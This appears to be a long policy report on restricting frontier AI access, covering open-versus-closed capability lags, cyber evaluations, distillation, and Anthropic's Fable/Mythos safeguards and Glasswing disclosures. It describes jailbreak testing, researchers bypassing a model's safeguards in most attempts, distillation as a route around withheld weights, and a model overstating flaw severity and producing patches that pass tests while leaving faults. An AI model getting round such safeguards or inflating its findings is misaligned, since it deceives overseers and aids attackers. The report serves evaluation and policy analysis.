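Other methods mostly give a lag of four to ten months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, and found open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so this lead means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported a larger gap, with DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models.

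The estimates disagree partly because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests, but eight to ten months behind on the eight whose contents were private. If some developers tune their models to the public tests, the lag measured on those tests makes a restriction look less useful than it is.

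The lag also varies by task. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* tracked 18 tests and found that the average lag stayed just under five months. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, but it grew on most of the other tests. The date in the title was a forecast, and on that day Raschka found that the best open model was three months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

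### Why an average can mislead about one dangerous skill

A company that withholds a model because of one skill needs to know how far ahead it is at that skill. In July 2026 CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a leading Chinese open-weight model with several American ones, including Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. These are some of the scores, in percent, with standard errors:

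| Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Advanced high school mathematics | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.0 ± 3.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| Building exploits for browser flaws | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |

The open model, GLM-5.2, averages 66 across the five tests, about four-fifths of the closed Mythos Preview's 83. Its score for building exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system, is less than two-fifths of Mythos Preview's. Both models get nearly everything right on the mathematics and science tests, so those tests add little information, and including them in an average makes models look closer than they are on hard tasks.

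Even a score for a single skill can hide a model's failure at the most serious part of it. Later in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported Kimi K3's results on the same kind of exploit test. The test gives partial credit for steps such as making the browser crash, and Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, better than GLM-5.2. But it did not reach the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, in any of the 41 cases. The best closed models did so in about 20. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind overall when it came out.

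An average can also make a model look safer than it is. The two institutes had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to 28.5, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 percent and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no defenders to notice a noisy failure.

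The number of months by which open models lag behind closed ones is a poor guide to the size of the next jump in capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the open model GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from up to seven months earlier on the long ones. The open models of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI puts about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. AISI therefore warned that its result did not predict whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview.

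The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and published its weights about two weeks later. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos. In Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". This was about five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The company had expected many others to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the first one was early.

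Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its rival's model is dangerous. Other testers found a larger gap. AsiaOne reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, estimated a lag of about four months. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* reported a longer lag, based on Epoch's index of hacking tests.

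The estimates for this model range from near-parity to a lag of more than half a year. The testers used different tasks, and a model can be good at turning a known flaw into an attack but poor at carrying out a long attack on a network. A company deciding whether its restriction still works should check how often open models complete the step that attackers find hardest.

### How rivals learn from a closed model's answers

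Users can still see a model's answers when its weights are private. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model to give similar answers, without ever seeing the first model's weights. The second model still needs its own general training, but imitating good answers takes fewer resources than working out how to produce them.

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University had one of OpenAI's models write 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make and followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model in a small comparison. Meta had restricted LLaMA's weights to researchers and OpenAI had not released its model's weights, but the Stanford team needed only research access to LLaMA and a paid OpenAI account.

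American officials and companies now accuse Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation on a large scale. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), the White House argued that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only seem comparable on selected tests. Lebovic replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, and cited the hacking skills of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

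Distillation is a cheap way to start training a model, and the model can surpass its teacher if the developer then trains it further by other means. Hacking suits this well because a computer can check whether an exploit works. The developer can let the model try thousands of times and reward the successes, without a teacher to imitate.

Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to vetted partners, so Z.ai had no ordinary way to collect its answers and train GLM-5.3 on them. Z.ai could have learned general reasoning from weaker models on public sale, but nothing published so far shows how much it did. *GLM-5.3*, an issue of the AI research newsletter Interconnects, gives a simpler explanation for the model, that Z.ai "is very good at what they do". Z.ai's researchers have been publishing models in the same series since 2021.

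A model that only a few dozen known organisations can use is hard to distil, because the seller would notice one of them sending millions of questions. A narrow version on public sale is easier to distil. Its safety classifier may block answers about hacking, but a rival can still collect its answers about ordinary programming, which is much of what a hacker needs to know. Sellers can cap the number of questions, hide the model's intermediate reasoning, or look for suspicious patterns, as Anthropic does with a classifier on Fable 5. All of these measures can also hinder honest customers who use the model heavily.

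### VibeVoice and narrowing after release

In the cases so far, the developer restricted a model from the start, but Microsoft tried to restrict one after publishing it. *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, records that Microsoft published the speech model on 25 August 2025. The model could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, suitable for podcasts, and could copy a voice from a recording.

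Eleven days later, on 5 September, Microsoft removed the code. It had found people using the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not describe those uses. In the first version of its notice, preserved in a copy of the page from that December, Microsoft said it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". No developer could be confident of that once people had the model on their own computers. Microsoft no longer includes the promise in the current notice, which states only that it removed the code.

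Removing the code made VibeVoice less convenient to use, but as with DialoGPT, people could still use the model. In 2026, Microsoft's page still linked to the weights of the 1.5-billion-weight version, and Microsoft still hosted them on Hugging Face, where the listing showed about 35,000 downloads. Microsoft's list did not include the larger version, but someone else had uploaded a copy to Hugging Face. That copy's page has instructions for running it with a widely used free software library instead of Microsoft's code, and a short script for cloning a voice from a recording.

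The same page lists uses that the licence does not cover, including impersonating someone without their "explicit, recorded consent". It also describes safeguards, including a spoken disclaimer in every audio file, an inaudible watermark and a log of requests. But Microsoft's log can't record the requests of a fraudster who runs the model at home, and a spoken disclaimer is easy to cut out of a recording.

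On 3 December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller model, VibeVoice-Realtime, with a fixed set of voices already converted into the form the model uses. It restricted the voices partly "to mitigate deepfake risks" and partly to make the model respond faster. Anyone who wanted a different voice had to contact the team. Later that month Microsoft added voices in nine languages and 11 styles of English, which gave users more variety without a ready-made way to copy a particular person's voice.

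This resembles OpenAI's first product with six preset voices, except that OpenAI kept its model on its own servers. People can download and alter Microsoft's small model, and a skilled developer might be able to add voices. But that developer would have to build something Microsoft never published, whereas users of the August model only had to keep the copies they already had.

Many people seem to have been content with the narrow version. Hugging Face listed about 649,000 downloads of the fixed-voice model, 18 times as many as for the older model that can clone voices. Downloads overstate the number of users when one program fetches the same file many times, and people may also have chosen the fixed-voice model because it is smaller, faster and runs on cheaper machines. Still, the figures suggest that leaving out cloning did not ruin the product.

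The December restriction probably prevented little cloning, because the August model was still available. Alibaba then released Qwen3-TTS in January. Microsoft would have had a better chance of delaying misuse by releasing the narrow version first and watching how people used it, as OpenAI did with the smaller versions of GPT-2.

### Weights that developers narrowed before release

Some developers in biology have shared the weights of a capable model but limited them in advance. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, including drugs. When the companies announced it in May 2024, scientists could use it only through a website with a daily limit. After many complained that they couldn't check the results, DeepMind released the code that November and offered the weights to academics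 who applied.

The terms allow only non-commercial use and forbid distillation, which here means training a similar model on AlphaFold 3's predictions. They protect Isomorphic's business as well as the public, because Isomorphic uses the technology to develop drugs. Within a week, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that companies may also use. The restriction on AlphaFold 3 therefore kept a comparable free model from drug companies for about six months, the same as for GPT-2. In both cases the developer had published enough about its methods for others to follow them.

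The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 with several partners in February 2025. The model was trained on a huge collection of genomes and can generate new DNA sequences. Anyone can download it, but because of the danger of misuse, its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. In their tests the model did poorly on such viruses, as they had intended.

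Later evaluations found that people with suitable data and expertise could restore part of the missing ability by training the model further. The exclusion still deters people who lack these, but it does less against the well-equipped groups that worry biosecurity experts most. The evaluations measured how well the model handles genetic sequences, and many difficult steps lie between that and causing harm.

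Even when an exclusion of this kind works, scientists who study the excluded viruses to make vaccines get a worse tool than scientists who study bacteria. Unlike a company that runs a model on its own servers, the developer of a downloadable model can't restore the missing ability for approved users without giving them a second file, which they could leak.

### What a delay is worth

A delay has some value even if nobody uses it to prepare. Suppose a capability would cause $10 million of fraud a month once it became freely available, and a company delays that by five months. If the fraudsters have no good substitute in the meantime, the delay prevents $50 million of losses. If banks also use those months to improve their checks, and this cuts fraud by 30 percent for the following year, the preparation prevents another $36 million. Without the preparation, fraud would reach its full level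 as soon as the delay ended.

For software flaws, the main benefit of a delay may be the time it gives people to fix them, because a flaw that nobody has fixed stays just as dangerous. If finding a flaw takes two months, the software's maker needs another month to write a repair, and users take three more to install it, a five-month lead ends before users are safe. Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners found flaws faster than they could get them fixed.

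A repair can help attackers by showing where the flaw was. Firefox's developers publish changes to the browser's code before the update reaches users. In a controlled test that Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from such changes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A defender who repairs a flaw during the delay but is slow to deliver the update may therefore leave users exposed to anyone with an open model.

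In June 2026, two months before GLM-5.3 came out, the leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said AI models were only months from greatly accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion in the industry about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

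People disagree about whether defenders can keep up once the delay is over. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated and says that a gang of extortionists can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both can be right about different defenders. A browser maker can send a fix to millions of computers within days, while a hospital may depend on old equipment that it can't take out of service.

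Z.ai's delay helps with only part of this problem. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August the company said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners tested the model during the delay. Z.ai also added safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues later used simple techniques to get around them in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. Two weeks may be enough for specialists to test a model and warn a few software makers, but a hospital would have barely begun to schedule its updates.

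## One model sold in two versions, public and restricted

A seller can narrow face search by limiting which photos it searches, and voice cloning by limiting which voices it uses. A general language model has no similar part to limit. Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general strength at coding and reasoning, so a version that couldn't find flaws in software would probably also be worse at fixing them. To sell such a model to the public, a company has to leave the ability in place and block certain uses of it.

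Since June 2026, Anthropic has sold one model under two names. Claude Fable comes with safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos lifts some of those safeguards for approved customers.

### From a closed preview to a public release

Mythos Preview had no public version. Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described flaws the model had found that people and automated tools had missed for years. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. The programs' developers had patched all of these flaws by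 the announcement.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits. It did not plan to make the model generally available, but it hoped to sell other models of the same class once it had good enough safeguards.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, stated that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of Mythos-level models. In early June, Anthropic repeated that it had not built such safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 and called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that the company had gone from finding all existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version in less than three months.

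Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, so the short interval doesn't show that they were poor. But the company itself decided when they were strong enough, and it gave no threshold that an outsider could check, either in the May update or at the June launch.

Within days Anthropic took both new models offline to comply with a government directive, and later restored them. It released version 5.2 of both on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as in June, in which one underlying model is available to all users as Fable and to organisations that apply as Mythos.

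### How one model becomes two products

Fable 5's safety classifiers screen for requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it instead. TechSpot described the switch as silent, but Anthropic says it tells users each time.

Falling back to a weaker model makes the classifier's mistakes less disruptive than refusing would. A student whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets an answer from a good model. Somebody planning an attack gets only what Opus 4.8 is able and willing to provide, so the choice of fallback model is part of the safeguard.

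The cybersecurity classifiers cover writing exploits and other parts of an attack, such as scouting a target or moving from one computer to the next inside a network. The biology and chemistry classifiers were even broader at launch and caught most requests in those fields. On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the block because it worried about well-resourced groups doing risky research and because its models had become better at scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Scientists need this skill to design gene therapies, but someone else could use it to design a dangerous virus.

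Anthropic can lift each safeguard separately. In June, members of Project Glasswing got the model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. This lets a drug researcher get help with proteins without also getting a tool for breaking into networks, whereas a company that relies on vetting alone usually has to give each customer full access or none.

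Anthropic's 30-day retention of traffic also covers customers who reach these models through other companies' cloud platforms. The company says it doesn't train new models on this data and logs every time an employee looks at it. But eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention until Anthropic finishes a planned system, described in *Claude Fable 5.2*, that will run the safety monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, Anthropic gives up its means of spotting attacks spread over many requests from these customers.

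The prices suggest that Anthropic did not split the model to make money from the better version. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the 5.2 versions both cost $8 and $40. Anthropic was going to charge Glasswing members $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out, so the price of the restricted model fell by more than half when the public one appeared. Equal prices don't rule out other commercial motives, such as publicity or closer ties with large customers.

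### What the safeguards cost honest users

In Anthropic's early data, the classifiers sent requests to the weaker model in less than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic says Fable 5 works as well as Mythos 5 in the other sessions.

An average like this can hide a large effect on a few users. If four of every 100 users were biologists or security workers, and all of their sessions fell back while nobody else's did, the average would be 4 percent. The product would be nearly useless for those four users' work, though most customers would notice nothing.

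The figure also doesn't show how many flagged sessions were dangerous. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifiers flag 4 percent of all sessions. Even if they catch every malicious session, 399 of every 400 flagged sessions belong to people who meant no harm. Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. It has since changed the biology safeguards and says the change substantially reduces false positives.

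One later result suggests that the remaining loss in performance is small for some kinds of research. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a test of scientific work done by AI agents, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. This is the only test for which Anthropic's comparison gives scores for both versions. It lists only Mythos for cybersecurity and protein design, so the loss in the restricted fields is unknown.

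### How the safeguards held up in testing

With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks. Nobody tried to get around the safeguards in that test, so it shows only that they stop direct requests. An outside partner also tried single-message harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

The greater worry is a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different requests. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding one, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. Professional testing organisations also failed to find one for long tasks. But Anthropic disclosed that Britain's AISI had made progress towards one during a brief initial test.

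A thousand hours of testing without finding a jailbreak provides only limited reassurance. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, that result is still compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with one every 330 hours or so. One person working full time would take about two months to work 330 hours, and a team of ten would take less than a week. The people most likely to make money from a jailbreak may also be more skilled or more patient than the average bounty hunter.

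AISI's result is also incomplete. The institute made progress towards a jailbreak but did not achieve one, and it may have run into an obstacle it could not pass. Still, the bounty hunters' failure is weaker evidence that the model is hard to jailbreak, because AISI's specialist team got further in a short time. Anthropic aimed only to catch jailbreaks before anyone used them at scale. Testing this would require measuring how quickly the company notices a successful attack, which neither the bounty nor AISI's brief test did.

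### Selling the results instead of the model

In August Anthropic began letting business customers scan their code for flaws with Mythos 5 through its Claude Security tool. The product is narrow by design, and customers receive a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but can't talk to the model. A person has to approve each repair.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains the reasoning. The riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it towards harm. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has far less opportunity to do that. Anthropic is also helping other security companies build Mythos into their products on the same terms.

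This is more like Google's celebrity tool than Fable. The software determines what comes out, so Anthropic doesn't have to judge the intention behind each question. But a list of a program's flaws is useful to attackers as well as to its owner, so the design relies on customers scanning only code they own. A security team that needs to investigate an intrusion or test its own network still has to apply for access to the model.

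A seller can turn an open-ended language model into a narrow product by building a separate tool for each task. The advantage of Fable's classifiers is that they leave most of the model's uses open, including those that nobody at Anthropic has thought of.

### How OpenAI and Google drew the line

OpenAI reached a similar arrangement, but its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began by basing access on users' identity. It admitted individuals while Anthropic was still choosing organisations. According to Axios, only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners get OpenAI's cyber models without restrictions. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, to government-approved customers first.

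The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called their common strategy "selective access". In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Liu applied to this programme after enrolling in OpenAI's, and described the two as similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

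Google was stricter with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September it said it would withhold the model, then its most powerful, from the public for now, as AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Four weeks later the model's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, was also open only to selected users, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis.

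In April, Anthropic also withheld a whole model, Mythos Preview, from the public. When a model is withheld, the public has no classifier to get around, so only people who have been given access or who steal the model can misuse it. But everybody else loses its help with translation, accounting and ordinary programming because of what a few people might do in one or two fields. With Fable, the public gets nearly all of that help, but a classifier might miss some misuse.

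By late 2026, the names of Anthropic's models were a poor guide to which ones were dangerous. Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6 percent on a test of simulated cyberattacks, while Mythos 5.1, a restricted model, scored 61.7 percent. Opus 5.5 also scored higher at rediscovering known flaws, with 81.3 percent against 78.3 percent. The public can use Opus 5.5 only because it too has safeguards. This may also be why flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8 instead of the newest Opus model. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5.

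### Whether other models pose the same risk

Alex Stamos, a Stanford University security expert and former chief security officer at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. He found no risks that weren't also present in other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters in June that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action against the model, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

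Stamos was talking about Fable 5, the version with the safeguards. If they work, Fable should pose no more risk than other models on sale, so his assessment is what Anthropic would hope to hear. It doesn't show how dangerous the same model would be without them, so it isn't an argument that restricting Mythos was pointless. His evidence was also limited to one analysis of Amazon's research. He is chief product officer of Corridor, an AI security company, though he has no obvious interest in defending Anthropic.

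Judging the restriction on Mythos requires knowing whether people can find the same flaws with tools they already have. The start-up Aisle showed that cheap open-weight models could spot some of Mythos Preview's best-known discoveries when pointed at the right code. A second case didn't depend on such help. VulnCheck, a company that tracks security flaws, reported in June that Aisle had found and fixed one of the flaws on Anthropic's list well before Anthropic reported it. That flaw was in Temporal, a tool for running business processes, and Anthropic's records list it as low severity. Aisle's success therefore shows that others can reach some of the same results, but not necessarily the most dangerous ones.

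In early September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic had then marked only two of its findings as duplicates. By November it had marked more than 1,600, over a fifth of the entries on its public list. If people without Mythos had also found all of these flaws, good substitutes were already in wide use. But some duplicates may have come from Glasswing members using the same model, or from Anthropic's own tools reporting a flaw twice.

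Other evidence suggests that Mythos Preview was well ahead when it came out. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6, which anyone could use. The comparison wasn't controlled, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. But Opus 4.6 went first and may have found the easiest flaws, which makes the difference more striking.

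Anthropic wrote in May that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that these models were worse at exploiting flaws. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used the public Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. A public model may be nearly as useful as Mythos to defenders with a backlog of ordinary bugs, and to attackers who need only one such bug. The restriction matters most against people who want to break into well-defended software, but it became much less effective against them when GLM-5.3 came out in August.

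### What Project Glasswing has fixed

If restricting Mythos gave defenders a head start, the number of flaws they repaired is one measure of how they used it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) copied the first counts to a security mailing list in May (*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The September figure for reports is an estimate from Garrity's analysis of the list behind the dashboard.

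| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to developers | Patched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | about 2,300 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Published figures for repairs conflict. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to developers. He drew on VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which found only 15 new fixes since September and called the result "a staggering failure".

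In *Glasswing* (2026), the German site KIberblick checked these numbers against the dashboard. It explains that the 217 are entries marked "fixed" on Anthropic's detailed list, while the dashboard's 629 also include flaws that developers repaired without replying to Anthropic. By the dashboard's count, developers patched 208 flaws between September and November. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and ended its analysis with an ad for its own products.

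By November, developers had patched only about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, down from about 18 percent in early September. The share fell because Anthropic sent out reports much faster than developers could deal with them. Some developers had asked the company in the spring to slow down. The share of reported flaws is a fairer measure than the share of all 37,966 findings, most of which no person has checked.

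Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings and judged 94.2 percent of them to be real, though that figure includes duplicates and flaws the developers don't intend to fix. It doesn't cover the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent to developers without an independent check, often because the developers had asked for everything.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, received 45 of Anthropic's reports. Of the 34 he had published by early November, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-examined one, but Anthropic's model tends to exaggerate elsewhere too. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the developers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical in severity, and the developers agreed with that level for only 51.3 percent.

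Even a genuine patch may not remove the danger. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complicated flaws, using the looser safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber programmes. Few of the patches closed every known attack route without breaking something else. Some passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. Neither model was Mythos, and six difficult flaws are not a fair sample of all software. Still, the result suggests that skilled programmers will remain the bottleneck for a while, however many defenders get access.

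The public dashboard also omits fixes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can make quietly after using Mythos on their own products, and these may be most of the benefit. Mozilla's 271 repairs to one version of Firefox outnumber all the entries Anthropic has marked as fixed. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Paid staff at such companies can repair their own code at once, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers.

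The head start was too short, at least for open-source software. When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 around the end of August, developers had patched fewer than one in five of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of the flaws its models had found.

### More recorded flaws and the share attackers use

Software flaws of all kinds reached record numbers in 2026. Organisations around the world list publicly known flaws in a shared catalogue under identifiers called CVEs. In November, the technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's total had passed 100,000. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent.

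If attackers exploit a steady share of a growing number of flaws, the harm grows too. At 1.4 percent, they would exploit 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, more than double the number for the previous year, when the total was less than half as large. But a longer catalogue is partly good news, because the flaws were already in the software, and one is usually listed when somebody reports it and can start repairing it.

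VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic, about half a percent. Most of the surge therefore came from people using other tools, which supports the view that finding flaws with AI doesn't require Mythos. The figure of 442 undercounts what Mythos found, because a Glasswing member that discovers a flaw in its own product has no reason to credit Anthropic. The count also treats all flaws equally, whether they are trivial or would let an attacker take over a bank.

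Attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws. VulnCheck took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But the project aimed to repair flaws before attackers could use them, so a low count would also be expected if the project worked. At the general rate of 1.4 percent, attackers would have exploited about six, and with numbers this small the difference between two and six could be due to chance.

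None of these totals can show what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, because Anthropic restricted the model everywhere at once and researchers have no comparison group. There might have been more attacks, more repairs, or both.

Researchers could at least measure how good the substitutes were. For each flaw on its list, Anthropic publishes a hash, a code computed from the flaw's details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once they are public, anyone can check that they match it. Anthropic also gives the date it recorded the flaw, though this comes from its own files. As the details become public, researchers could count how many of the flaws people without access to Mythos had reported in the meantime, and how soon. They could also run open-weight models on the unrepaired versions of the programs without telling them where to look. If those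 models found most of the serious flaws, the restriction would have gained little time. The count would still leave out flaws that criminals found and kept to themselves.

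## Who gets the restricted version and who decides

Anthropic gave the defenders it admitted to Claude Mythos Preview a head start. Everyone else went without the model, including people with honest purposes. Whether that was fair depends on how sellers choose their customers and what excluded users lose.

### How sellers choose their customers

Sellers tend to choose customers by traits they can easily check. Google admitted only media companies to its celebrity tool. Microsoft sells face matching only to customers who already have a Microsoft account team, and OpenAI refers businesses that want a custom voice to its sales staff. A seller knows more about a customer it already deals with, but a new customer may be just as trustworthy.

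When choosing partners for Project Glasswing, Anthropic considered how much damage an attack on each organisation could do. It estimated in June 2026 that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When places are scarce, this rule protects the most people per place. Small organisations outside the project can also benefit if a partner repairs software they use. But the rule does nothing for a small water company that wrote its own control software, even if an attack would cut off a whole town's water.

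Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more, based in more than 15 countries, including Australia, Canada, France and India, according to Business Today (2026). Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Many came from industries that had been poorly represented, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic did not publish the names, but SecurityWeek listed several companies that had announced their own membership, including the security firms Dragos and Tenable, the telecoms company BT and the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi.

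Anthropic thought that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number was only 200,000, Project Glasswing had room for about one in a thousand of them.

Anthropic's announcements name no rejected applicants. Glasswing was invitation-only, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), so an organisation could miss out without anyone considering it. When Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, an Anthropic executive told Axios that the company had no clear timeline for a programme with standard applications. By October, security teams could apply for several levels of access.

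Nationality became another criterion over the summer. In early September, Anthropic announced the next version in *Made with Fable 5.1* and made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of US organisations. It had welcomed foreign partners three months earlier, and was still discussing with the US government when it could admit other organisations.

Some programmes select users by institution. Anthropic offers a discounted plan to scientists who lead research at an academic or nonprofit institution. Once verified, they can add other members of their lab. But verification did not give them access to Anthropic's stronger models for biology and chemistry, where they were still limited to the weaker Opus models.

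### What excluded biologists lose

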